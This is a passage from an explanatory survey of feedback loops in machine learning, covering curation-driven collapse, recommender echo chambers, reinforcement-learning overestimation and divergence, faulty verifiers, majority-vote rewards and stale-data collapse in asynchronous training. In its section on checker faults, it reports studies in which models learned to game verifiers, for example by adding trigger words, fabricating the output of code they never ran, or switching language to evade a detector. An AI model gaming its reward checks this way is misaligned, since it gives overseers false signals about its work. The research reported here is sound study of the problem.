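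When users' tastes are fixed, the item they like best takes over, but when tastes change, any item can, because a state where the model produces only that item and users prefer it is an equilibrium. The starting point determines which item takes over. Wei and colleagues prove this for items that begin with more than three quarters of the output and users who already favour them. In their simulation, an image generator that began with only about 10% aeroplanes produced over 95% after 20 rounds when the simulated users initially wanted aeroplanes. When the users initially wanted cats, cats took over.

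However, that run provides little evidence about changing tastes. With β at 0.01, preferences can move at most 18% of the way to a new target in 20 rounds, and the target in this run was what the users already wanted. Fixed preferences would therefore have given nearly the same result.

With enough reference data, the system has a single equilibrium, which it reaches from any starting point. In the simulation, 90% reference data kept all ten kinds of picture close to equal shares. At the selectivity used there, however, the proof of a single equilibrium covers only training sets in which the user-selected share is below about one part in ten billion. Even for users who choose almost at random, the limit is one sixth. Careful selection of the reference data seems to work much better than this guarantee implies. With 33% reference data, weighted towards four kinds of picture that the researchers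 wanted to protect, each of the four still had more than 8% of the output after 20 rounds.

### Several models

A user who checks one chatbot's answer by asking another may not get independent evidence. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. Counting their agreement as two separate opinions repeats the gardener's mistake.

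Models that train on each other's output can also undo the effect of human selection. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, trained two image generators together, one for users who like warm colours and one for users who like cool ones. Adding more human-selected pictures to the warm generator's training data improved its score with its own users as long as no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the other generator. With a larger share, the same addition lowered its score.

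Part of the reason is that some of the selected pictures came from the generator with the opposite taste. Zhang and colleagues show that the score can fall even if the selected data lean in the right direction. In their example, the loop gain is −1.64 in one direction, so retraining would swing ever more widely and never reach the equilibrium they analyse. The effect can also occur in a stable loop. Suppose extra selection makes pictures one unit warmer and, as a side effect, one unit darker. The second generator learns the darkness and passes half of it back each round, so the darkness builds up to two units. If each unit of darkness also reduces warmth by 0.8 units through the second generator, the pictures end up 0.6 units colder than before. Zhang and colleagues prove that, as with a single model, a large enough share of real data leads to one stable outcome.

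Sharing a single model can reduce variety even without feedback. In *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) describe each writer's style as a mixture of what the writer prefers and what the language model suggests, with a weight of λ on the suggestion. Suppose one writer prefers to use a certain construction in 10% of sentences and another in 50%. If λ is 0.5 for both, the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 20. Retraining the model on the writers' own text changes the style it pulls them toward, but the gap is still 20 points, the same as if the developer never updated the model.

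A personal model for each author preserves more of the difference. The gap is 30 points if each model gets two thirds of its feedback from its own author and the rest from everyone, and it stays at 40 if all the feedback comes from that author. These figures follow from the equations, and nobody has yet fitted λ to real writers. Personal models also have a drawback that a measure of variety cannot detect. Qiu and colleagues point out that personalisation replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones, in which each user's own errors can be fed back to them as confirmation.

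### Popularity loops and echo chambers in recommenders

Recommendation systems had such feedback loops long before chatbots. *Taming Recommendation Bias with Causal Intervention on Evolving Personal Popularity* (2025) describes popularity bias as recommending popular items more often than their popularity warrants. The size of this excess determines how the loop behaves.

If a site recommends two equally good songs in proportion to their past plays, and people play what it recommends, each song's share of plays settles at a random value, as in the police urn with equal crime rates. If the site instead recommends in proportion to the square of past plays, a song with 55% of plays gets 60% of recommendations. The gain is about 2 near an even split, so one song ends up with almost all the plays. Plays that don't depend on the site reduce the gain. If three quarters of plays come from people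 who search for songs themselves and like both equally, the gain falls to 0.5 and the songs return to equal shares.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) tested such a loop by showing groups of AI agents recommendations based on their group's earlier choices. The agents herded, even though neither their models nor the available options changed. The paper also cites early evidence that mixed groups of people and AI agents keep more diversity, or end up less polarised, than groups of AI agents alone.

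The claim that a system creates echo chambers is stronger, because it involves a change in people's opinions as well as in what they see. The related term "filter bubble" has had so many meanings that Michiels and colleagues proposed a measurable definition, which *Change Your Perspective, Widen Your Worldview!* (2025) quotes. They define it as a fall over time in the diversity of a user's recommendations, caused by the choices of those who run or use the system. Recommendations can narrow in this sense without making anyone's views more extreme.

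Studies of real users have produced mixed evidence on echo chambers, and systematic reviews have not settled the matter. Qiu and colleagues list randomised trials, observational studies and simulations that found echo chambers, and others that did not. One 2024 paper by Hosseinmardi and colleagues appears on both lists. In experiments on YouTube, cited in *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendations had limited effects on polarisation.

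A small effect after a short exposure is evidence that a few sessions of recommended videos do not radicalise the typical viewer. It is weaker evidence about a loop that runs for years, because a bias builds up slowly when the gain is just below 1. But nobody has shown that the gain is that high, and people also get news and opinions from outside the site, which lowers the gain.

Users' preferences also affect filter bubbles. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026), a news recommender showed people the political leanings it had inferred about them and let them change the settings. Most moved towards less extreme news, but some chose more extreme news. Many of those who moved to the centre also got a less politically diverse selection of articles, so by the definition above they had moved into a different filter bubble.

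## Wrong signals and errors that reinforce themselves

Suppose a navigation app uses logs of past trips to estimate how long a delivery route takes, and the true average is 30 minutes. If poor satellite reception adds or removes about 5 minutes at random, the errors mostly cancel, and the average of 100 trips is typically off by half a minute. But if the app starts its clock 2 minutes early on every trip, averaging more trips doesn't remove the error, and the estimate settles at 32 minutes.

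The app can also learn from its own errors. Suppose it has no log for some trips and fills each gap with its latest estimate plus 2 minutes for parking, even though the estimate already includes parking time. Each retraining then builds on the last overestimate. As with the photo classifiers that learned from their own labels, the error can grow without limit unless real data keep coming in, in which case it levels off.

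Random error shrinks with more data, while systematic error shifts the value the learner settles on. Errors the learner generates itself can compound, and in reinforcement learning, ordinary random error can turn into this kind.

### How noise becomes overestimation

The value of an action is the total reward a learner can expect after taking it, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. Many methods, including the widely used Q-learning, estimate this total after a single step by adding the reward from that step to γ times their own estimate for the best action in the next state. Researchers call this bootstrapping.

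When a learner picks the action with the highest estimated value, that estimate tends to be too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the learner's estimate of each has an independent random error with a standard normal distribution. Each estimate averages 0, but the larger of the two averages 1/√π, or about 0.56. This is because the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the gap between them, and here the sum averages 0 and the gap averages 2/√π. With ten such actions, the largest estimate averages about 1.54.

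Bootstrapping spreads this error to earlier states. If γ is 0.9, an overestimate of 0.56 in one state adds 0.51 to the estimates in the state before it. If the earlier state also offers two actions with new errors of the same size, choosing between them adds another 0.56. Along a chain of such states, the overestimate approaches 5.6, the solution of x = 0.9x + 0.56, even though every reward is 0. This equation has the same form as the video site's, with γ as the loop gain.

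Overestimation is often harmless. If the learner overrates every action by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly. If it overrates one action, it will try that action, get a poor result and lower the estimate, which is negative feedback. A learner that learns only from a fixed log of someone else's decisions can't make this correction, and its estimates are noisiest for the actions that appear least often in the log.

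A double estimator removes the upward bias by keeping two sets of estimates based on separate data. It uses one set to pick the best action and the other to estimate that action's value. In the example with two worthless actions, the second estimate averages 0, so the bias of 0.56 disappears. When the actions differ in value, however, a double estimator is biased downwards. If one action is worth 1 and the other 0, with the same noise as before, the first set picks the better action only 76% of the time. The double estimate then averages 0.76, compared with 1.20 for the ordinary method and a true value of 1.

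### Estimates that diverge

Bootstrapping can also make estimates grow without any noise. The simplest version of an example due to John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy has two states and a single parameter, w. The learner estimates the value of the first state as w and that of the second as 2w. All rewards are 0, so w = 0 would be exactly right. The data contain only moves from the first state to the second. After each move, the learner compares its estimate w with the target γ·2w and closes a fraction α of the gap, where α is the learning rate:

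w ← w + α(2γw − w) = w · (1 + α(2γ − 1))

If γ is above 0.5, the multiplier is above 1 and w grows without limit. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.08, so a w of 1 becomes 2.2 after 10 updates and about 2,200 after 100. A lower learning rate only slows this growth, because the target moves away faster than w approaches it. Lowering the rate fixes a different problem, where the learner overshoots its target.

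The example combines three ingredients, and without any one of them it would be stable:

- **Function approximation** means computing many values from a smaller number of shared parameters. Raising the first state's estimate by 1 raises the second's by 2. If the learner kept a separate entry for each state in a table, the second entry would stay put and the first would converge on γ times its value.
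- **Bootstrapping** puts w into its own target. If the learner waited for the actual total reward, the target would be 0 and each update would shrink w by 10%.
- **Off-policy data** cover situations in different proportions from those the learner's policy would meet. Here they show the learner arriving in the second state but never what happens next. If they also showed the episode ending there with no reward, each such update would multiply w by 1 − 4α, or 0.6. With small steps, w shrinks as long as the second state gets more than one update for every five of the first.

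Together these ingredients make divergence possible but not certain. At γ = 0.4, the same learner settles at the right answer. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) lists several common pitfalls, including assuming that convergence results for tables carry over to neural networks.

A target network is a copy of the learner's network that supplies the targets and stays frozen between occasional refreshes. In the example, w moves towards 1.8 times the frozen copy and stops there, so after 100 updates it is 1.8 instead of 2,200. But each refresh lets w grow by another factor of 1.8, and the threshold for divergence is still γ = 0.5, so the frozen copy slows the loop down without making it stable. A target network is more useful when the loop would settle anyway and the trouble comes from targets that shift at every step. A double estimator doesn't help here, because it corrects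 overestimation that comes from choosing between actions, and the example has no such choice.

### Checkers that make random mistakes

Developers now train many language models on mathematics and programming by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a program called a verifier marks each one right (1) or wrong (0). Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers that score above their group's average. This method avoids the bootstrapping problem because the marks come from outside the model, but verifiers make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% of which were correct. It also reports that some language models used as judges approved an answer consisting of a single colon.

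If the mistakes are random, one number summarises their effect:

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of correct answers rejected)

J is the average mark for correct answers minus the average mark for wrong ones. A verifier that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones has a J of 0.7, so its useful signal is 70% as strong as a perfect verifier's. When J is 0, the marks carry no information about which answers are correct, and when J is negative, training favours wrong answers.

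Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how much random error a model tolerates. They trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. With probability p, they inverted every test result for a group of answers. An inverted group pushes the model equally hard in the opposite direction, so the average push is 1 − 2p times what it would be without the errors.

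Training without inverted signals raised the average test score from 0.49 to 0.89. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the final score was within 1 percentage point of 0.89, and with 30% it was about 2 points lower. There were few runs, so the true loss at 20% could be nearly 3 points. The score fell substantially when 40% or more of groups were inverted. At 40%, only a fifth of the average training signal remains. Errors scattered within a group seemed to do more damage. Inverting 10% of individual test results lowered the score by about 3 points, while inverting 10% of whole groups barely changed it.

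Tolerance for wrong rewards depends on the model as well as on J. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B rose from 5% to 72% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of questions were inverted, and reached 76% without errors. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were inverted, although J is still 0.4 at that level and the theory predicts only slower learning.

Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the errors can average out, whereas a wrong answer key repeats the same error every time. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced some correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of the answers replaced, most models did about as well as with the original key. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even at 70%, but Llama models got worse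 at 50% and above. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast at every level of corruption, which suggests that it was memorising the answers, whether right or wrong.

These results contradict the general claim that incorrect feedback destabilises learning. Moderate random error mostly slows learning, and some models still learn when many of the reference answers are wrong. But the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, and few of the trained models have more than 32 billion parameters.

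### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A verifier's random mistakes can't reinforce themselves, because nothing the model writes makes them more likely. But if the verifier always passes answers with a certain feature, the model can make the error more common by producing that feature more often. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built faults of this second kind into a perfect checker for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, then used it to train two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps.

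| Fault in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Makes random mistakes | Rises more slowly, to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Rises more slowly, to a similar level |
| Rejects all correct answers in English | Rises much more slowly |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stalls |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stalls at 64.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls to 0.6% |

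Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy reached 85.6% with a faultless checker. False rejections did limited damage because the models could avoid them and still answer correctly. When the checker rejected answers in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

Under the "Certainly" fault, the models put the word in front of working that was mostly sound. Soon almost every answer passed, so no answer beat its group's average and learning stopped. Under the "python" fault, the models wrote code they couldn't run and made up its output. Each reward made this habit more common, which brought more rewards, and the models lost the ability to do the sums.

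Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many other trigger phrases. The outcome depended mainly on how often the model used the phrase before training and on whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Among phrases associated with bad answers, common ones led to collapse, while rare ones disappeared because correct answers received more of the early rewards.

A verifier's error rate before training is a poor guide to the harm it will do. In one test, researchers halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, so that it passed only overestimates or only underestimates. The verifier made fewer mistakes at first but produced worse models, probably because it pushed them steadily in one direction.

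When a perfect checker replaced the faulty one at every tenth step, models that would have stalled kept improving. But preventing the "python" collapse took a perfect check at every second step, and even then the models usually kept the trigger phrase and learned to combine it with correct working.

Faults that nobody planted can also either grow during training or stay limited. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a language model judged another model's outputs and tended to approve typical opening phrases. After training, 94% of the second model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". In another study, weak software tests passed some incorrect programs. This inflated the training score by 8.4 points, but it did not affect accuracy on held-out problems, and the false passes did not become more common over 800 steps. Presumably the model did not learn a reliable way to write incorrect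 programs that passed.

### Gains from random and false rewards

Some experiments appear to show that false feedback can work almost as well as correct feedback. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of them.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
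|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin flip) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The gains rarely carried over to other models. OLMo2-7B improved significantly only with correct rewards, and with false rewards, Llama models often gained nothing or got worse. Even Qwen's gains from the random, wrong-answer and box rewards shrank to between −0.4 and 4.5 points on the AIME 2025 contest, whose problems were newer than the model's training data.

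Random rewards favour no answer on average, so the improvement must come from something else. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that limits how much one round of updates can raise the probability of a token. If the limit is 20% of the current probability, a token at 50% can gain 10 percentage points, but a token at 1% can gain only 0.2. They argue that this reinforces the model's existing habits. Qwen often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. It did so in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards. Before training, 61% of the answers with code were correct, compared with 28% of the others. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points without any training. When the researchers switched clipping off, random rewards produced no reliable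 gain.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that the test problems were already in Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It never did so on a newer set of problems. Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly eroded the model's ability.

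Both explanations are disputed. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate that clipping gives too weak a signal to improve a model directly. They also report that random rewards improved Llama and QwQ models, and contamination of Qwen-Math would not explain those gains. In a 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues still favour the clipping explanation, but warn that large gains from random rewards need not reflect a real improvement in capability.

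A reward assigned by coin flip contains no information about which answers are right, so whatever the mechanism, the gains must come from abilities or memories the model already had. They are not evidence that a model can learn new mathematics from false feedback, but they show that a higher score on an old benchmark is weak evidence that a reward signal was good.

### Rewards from the model's own majority vote

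When no answer key exists, developers can let the model vote. It answers each problem several times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* works out what this does to the probability p of the majority answer. If training ran to completion on one round of votes, the new probability would be

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

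where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds. In practice each training step covers only part of this distance. The formula works the same way whether the majority answer is right or wrong, so voting strengthens whatever the model already tends to say.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also reports training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, rewards from voting worked as well as correct rewards. Then accuracy fell while the reward from voting kept rising. Tuning the settings delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and with the most stable settings it came after about 1,000 steps. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the model's self-assigned reward likewise jumped suddenly as its accuracy on held-out problems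 collapsed.

A wrong majority can still produce mostly correct rewards, which helps explain the early success. Suppose a model gives eight wrong answers, of which three are 9 and the other five are all different. The vote wrongly rewards the three 9s but correctly gives the other five nothing, so five of the eight rewards are correct. If all eight answers are 9 after more training, every reward is wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start but 92% of the rewards were. In another study, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps.

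The point of collapse depends heavily on the base model. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, reward accuracy fell to near zero by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B and by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. It stayed above 80% throughout for a related Qwen model that had already learned from worked solutions.

Rahman and colleagues likewise found that majority voting helped only models specialised in mathematics, while Qwen2.5-3B improved on science problems and then collapsed after 500 steps. Llama3.2-3B did improve under majority voting after they trained it on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, followed by about 43,500 problems with full written reasoning. It then also improved when 70% of its answer key was corrupted. Training on the same problems with only the final solutions didn't make voting work.

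Stability also depends on the number of training problems. Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable for 600 steps when trained on 128 problems or fewer, but not on 512 or more. In one test with 32 problems, nearly all the majority answers were wrong, yet the model still improved on other problems. The researchers suggest that such a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally. Majority voting may therefore be reasonably safe for brief training on a small set of problems, but unsafe as the main signal for long training.

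Limited outside checking can keep the loop from reinforcing its own errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that rewards the majority answer only if it also passes a check in the proof language Lean. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training on correct rewards. In another study, providing correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse, but only when the researchers chose which problems to label instead of picking them at random.

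## Delayed updates and unstable training

A correct signal can also destabilise learning if the model changes before the signal takes effect. Suppose the navigation app overestimates a route by 10 minutes, and two computers take turns correcting it. Each computer reads the estimate and calculates a correction that would remove 80% of the error, but applies it one turn late, after the other computer has changed the estimate.

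Both computers start from the same 10-minute error. The first subtracts 8 minutes, which leaves the estimate 2 minutes too high. The second then also subtracts 8 minutes, which leaves the estimate 6 minutes too low. The first computer last read the estimate when it was 2 minutes too high, so it subtracts another 1.6 minutes, although the estimate now needs to rise. This is the same overshoot as with the shower tap. A single computer with no delay would have cut the error to 2 minutes and then to 0.4.

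### How much delay a learner can tolerate

Staleness is the number of updates a learner has made since the model behind its data or correction was current. In the app example it is 1. Giladi, Nacson and colleagues (2019), in *At Stability's Edge*, describe a learner with a fixed staleness of τ by one equation:

x(t+1) = x(t) − ηa·x(t−τ)

Here x is the distance from a minimum of the loss, η is the learning rate, and a is the sharpness of the minimum, meaning how quickly the loss gets steeper as the model moves away. The product ηa is the share of the error that each correction is meant to remove, which is 0.8 for the app. A model with many parameters has a different sharpness in each direction, and the sharpest direction becomes unstable first.

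At the edge of stability, the error swings forever without growing or shrinking, so x(t) = cos(θt) for some angle θ. The change from one update to the next is then

x(t+1) − x(t) = −2 sin(θ/2) · cos(θ(t + ½) − π/2)

and the first equation requires it to equal −ηa · cos(θ(t − τ)). The two waves must have the same height, so ηa = 2 sin(θ/2). They must also have the same timing, so θ(t + ½) − π/2 = θ(t − τ), which gives θ = π/(2τ + 1). Together these give the threshold:

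ηa = 2 sin(π/(4τ + 2))

Other angles also satisfy the equation, but only at larger values of ηa, so a rising learning rate reaches this threshold first.

| Staleness τ | Threshold for ηa | Updates per swing at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 42 |
| 32 | 0.048 | 130 |

For long delays the threshold is close to π/(2τ + 1), so doubling the delay roughly halves the highest stable learning rate.

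The app has a threshold of 1, and its corrections of 80% are below it. If each correction were instead 120% of the error, a learner without delay would still settle, but the app would not:

| Error in minutes after update | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ηa = 0.8, one update late | 10 | 2 | −6 | −7.6 | −2.8 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 2.9 | −1.5 |
| ηa = 1.2, one update late | 10 | −2 | −14 | −11.6 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 12.9 | −10.1 | −25.5 |
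| ηa = 1.2, no delay | 10 | −2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a delay of one update, each round multiplies the size of the swing by the square root of ηa, which is about 0.89 in the first row and 1.10 in the second.

### A test on image classifiers

Giladi and colleagues tested the threshold on VGG-11, a neural network that sorted small photographs into ten categories. They trained it without delay for 10,000 passes through the data, until it had settled in a minimum. Then they added a delay, changed the learning rate and continued training to see whether the network left that minimum. As the theory predicts, the highest learning rate at which it stayed in the minimum was inversely proportional to the delay.

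In this test, networks that left the minimum settled again and were about as accurate as before. Networks trained from scratch with the same delay and learning rate typically ended up less accurate. A delay can therefore make a model worse even if training never diverges.

With a delay of 32 and no adjustment to the learning rate, another network, ResNet-44, classified 10% of the photographs correctly, which is no better than guessing. Dividing the learning rate by the delay raised this to 88.6%, compared with 90.4% for equivalent training without delay, and adding 30% more training raised it to 91.7%. With the lower learning rate alone, VGG-11 reached 61.4%, compared with 84.6% without delay, and it needed the extra training to catch up.

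Delay also changes the effect of momentum, a common technique that adds part of the previous update to the current one. Without delay, a momentum of 0.9 raises the threshold for ηa from 2 to 38, if new corrections are scaled down to keep the total step the same. With a delay of ten, the same momentum lowers the threshold from about 0.15 to 0.11, because it keeps applying corrections that are already out of date.

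On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a network trained with delay had an error rate of 28.1% with momentum and 25.5% without it, compared with 23.8% for training without delay. Giladi and colleagues also tried "shifted" momentum, in which each computer carries over only its own earlier updates. More momentum raises the threshold in this version, but the error rate was 25.4%, hardly better than without momentum.

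### Why language models learn from old answers

In the reinforcement learning described in the previous section, some of the language model's answers are far longer than others. If every machine waits for the longest answer in a batch, much of the hardware sits idle. Developers therefore increasingly use asynchronous training, in which some machines generate answers with a copy of the model while others update the model itself. The copy receives the latest parameters from time to time.

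Asynchronous training can save a lot of chip time. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve contest problems with software tools. Their asynchronous run reached about the same accuracy as a run that alternated between generating and updating, but took 169 hours of chip time instead of 420.

The drawback is that the model learns from answers that an older version wrote. In principle, weighting the answers corrects for this. If the old version would write an answer 10% of the time and the current one 20% of the time, the answer should count double. But the weight of a long answer is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the current model is just 1% more likely to choose each of 1,000 tokens, the weight is about 21,000, and that one answer dominates the update. Developers therefore cap the ratios, which prevents this but biases the update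 away from the one that the current model's own answers would give.

### When stale answers make training collapse

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, measured how staleness and the learning rate combine. GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, is the method that favours answers with above-average marks for their group. They used it to train two Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on 7,500 mathematics problems. The copy that generated answers stayed the same for 8, 16 or 32 updates before it received new parameters. For each of these synchronisation intervals they tried four constant learning rates. They counted a run as collapsed when the average mark on its training answers dropped abruptly and severely. Both models collapsed at the same recorded updates:

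| Synchronisation interval | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5×10⁻⁷ | 2×10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

The interval multiplied by the learning rate separates the stable runs from those that collapsed. It was at most 1.6×10⁻⁶ in every stable run and at least 3.2×10⁻⁶ in every run that collapsed. Further runs of the larger model, with an interval of 32 and learning rates from 5×10⁻⁸ to 8×10⁻⁸, stayed stable with products up to 2.56×10⁻⁶, so the boundary for that model lies between that value and 3.2×10⁻⁶.

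Every run that collapsed did so when the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate reached 3.2×10⁻⁵, whatever the interval. Lowering the learning rate can prevent a collapse or only postpone it. At an interval of 16, halving the rate from 2×10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁷ made training stable. At an interval of 32, the same change delayed the collapse from update 160 to update 320, so a run stopped at update 300 would have appeared stable.

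Song and colleagues continued the extra runs at low learning rates for about 1,400 updates to check that they were not collapsing late. If the timing rule had applied, these runs would have collapsed between updates 400 and 640. The main sweep used one random seed per setting, but repeats of the larger model's runs at an interval of 32 gave the same recorded collapse times with all three seeds tested. At the four lower learning rates, all three seeds stayed stable for 500 updates, although that is too short to rule out a late collapse at the two lowest rates.

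An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained on different problems with an interval of 16, also collapsed later at lower learning rates. Its total was 6.4×10⁻⁵, twice that of the Llama models, so developers would have to measure this total for each model and set-up.

The recorded times are imprecise because the researchers could date a collapse only by the first copy that failed. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and an interval of 32, the first new copy had already failed, so the collapse could have happened at any of the first 32 updates. At an interval of 8, it happened between updates 25 and 32. The data at this learning rate therefore can't show that staleness has no effect on timing. The evidence is better at 2×10⁻⁷, where the model collapsed between updates 145 and 160 at an interval of 16 and between 129 and 160 at an interval of 32.

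### How stale answers could create positive feedback

In Giladi and colleagues' equation, the learner fails by oscillating around the right value. Song and colleagues propose a different mechanism for language models, in which stale answers push the model further in the direction it has already moved.

This push comes partly from how GRPO scales the marks, dividing each mark's distance from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's marks. In a large group, the standard deviation is √(q(1−q)), where q is the share of correct answers. Suppose the old copy solves a problem 10% of the time and the updated model solves it 20% of the time. The standard deviation is 0.3 for the old copy's marks but would be 0.4 for marks on fresh answers. Dividing by 0.3 instead of 0.4 makes the update a third larger than it should be.

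The effect reverses on problems that the model usually solves. If the model has improved from solving 80% of them to solving 90%, the update is a quarter too small. The effect also disappears in groups of two or three answers, and the cap on the ratios tends to counteract it. The calculation shows that stale answers can reinforce the model's movement, but not that they do so overall.

The rest of the model is a feedback loop in s, which measures how consistently the updates to some of the parameters point in one direction, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). After each new copy, s becomes Φ(γ·s), where γ is proportional to the average staleness times the learning rate, and Φ is a curve that rises and levels off at 1. If Φ(r) = r/√(1 + r²), for example, any shared direction fades when γ is below 1, but when γ is 2, s settles at 0.87. A shared direction therefore persists only if the interval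 between copies times the learning rate exceeds a threshold.

The timing rule comes from the optimiser, which turns each calculated correction into a change in the parameters. The optimiser used here rescales corrections so that their strength has little effect on the size of the step. Once the updates all point the same way, each one therefore moves the model a fixed distance in that direction, proportional to the learning rate. If the model always collapses at the same distance from its starting point, halving the learning rate doubles the number of updates before collapse, whatever the staleness.

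Song and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently smooth training, the error caused by stale answers is at most proportional to the staleness times the learning rate. They assume that this error reinforces the drift, that the drift keeps its direction when a new copy arrives, that it reaches a constant speed, and that every run fails at a similar distance. They list measurements that would test these assumptions, such as comparing updates from stale and fresh answers for the same model, but leave them for future work.

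The example curve also fits the timing poorly. The larger Llama model's slowest run to collapse, at update 320, was at most 25% above the threshold. With the example curve, its drift would have reached only 60% of full speed, so it should have needed over 50% more total learning rate before collapsing than runs well above the threshold. The recorded times allow at most a third more. If the mechanism is right, the drift probably jumps almost to full speed as soon as a run crosses the threshold, which the general model allows but does not predict.

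### Whether staler answers bring collapse sooner

Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, found that collapse came sooner with staler answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Training on fresh answers was stable, but with a staleness of 8 it collapsed at about update 220, with 16 at about 150, and with 32 at about 130. The two experiments used the same basic method, batch size and group size, but they differed in several other ways:

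| | Qwen3-1.7B runs | Llama runs |
|---|---|---|
| Staleness | Constant at 8, 16 or 32 | Climbs from 0 to 7, 15 or 31, then resets |
| Learning rates | One | Four |
| Choice of tokens | Favours likely tokens and excludes the rarest | Uses the model's own probabilities |
| Date of collapse | When scores fell | When the failing copy was current |

An interval of 8 in the Llama runs gives an average staleness of 3.5, so a staleness of 8 in the Qwen runs is more severe. Excluding rare tokens may also create a mismatch between the answers and the model that is unrelated to delay. How the collapses were dated probably does not explain the disagreement. A fall in training marks shows up later when the answers are older, so correcting for this would make the stalest Qwen run collapse even earlier relative to the others.

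The results may still be compatible. Xu and colleagues tested only one learning rate, the one at which the Llama times are least precise. The effect of staleness also levelled off in the Qwen runs. Raising it from 8 to 16 brought the collapse forward by 70 updates, but raising it from 16 to 32 brought it forward by only another 20. Song and colleagues' model allows for this, because extra staleness speeds up the drift only until the drift reaches full speed. The Qwen runs lasted four to seven times as long as the Llama runs at the same learning rate, so they could have spent longer in the phase when staleness still matters. Testing the Qwen model at several learning rates, and dating the collapse to within a few updates, would settle the question.

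Both teams found that consecutive updates tend to point in similar directions in runs that collapse, while in stable training they soon become nearly perpendicular. This is consistent with either a drift in one direction or a slow oscillation. In the delayed equation with a staleness of 16, for example, corrections at the threshold point the same way for 33 updates before reversing.

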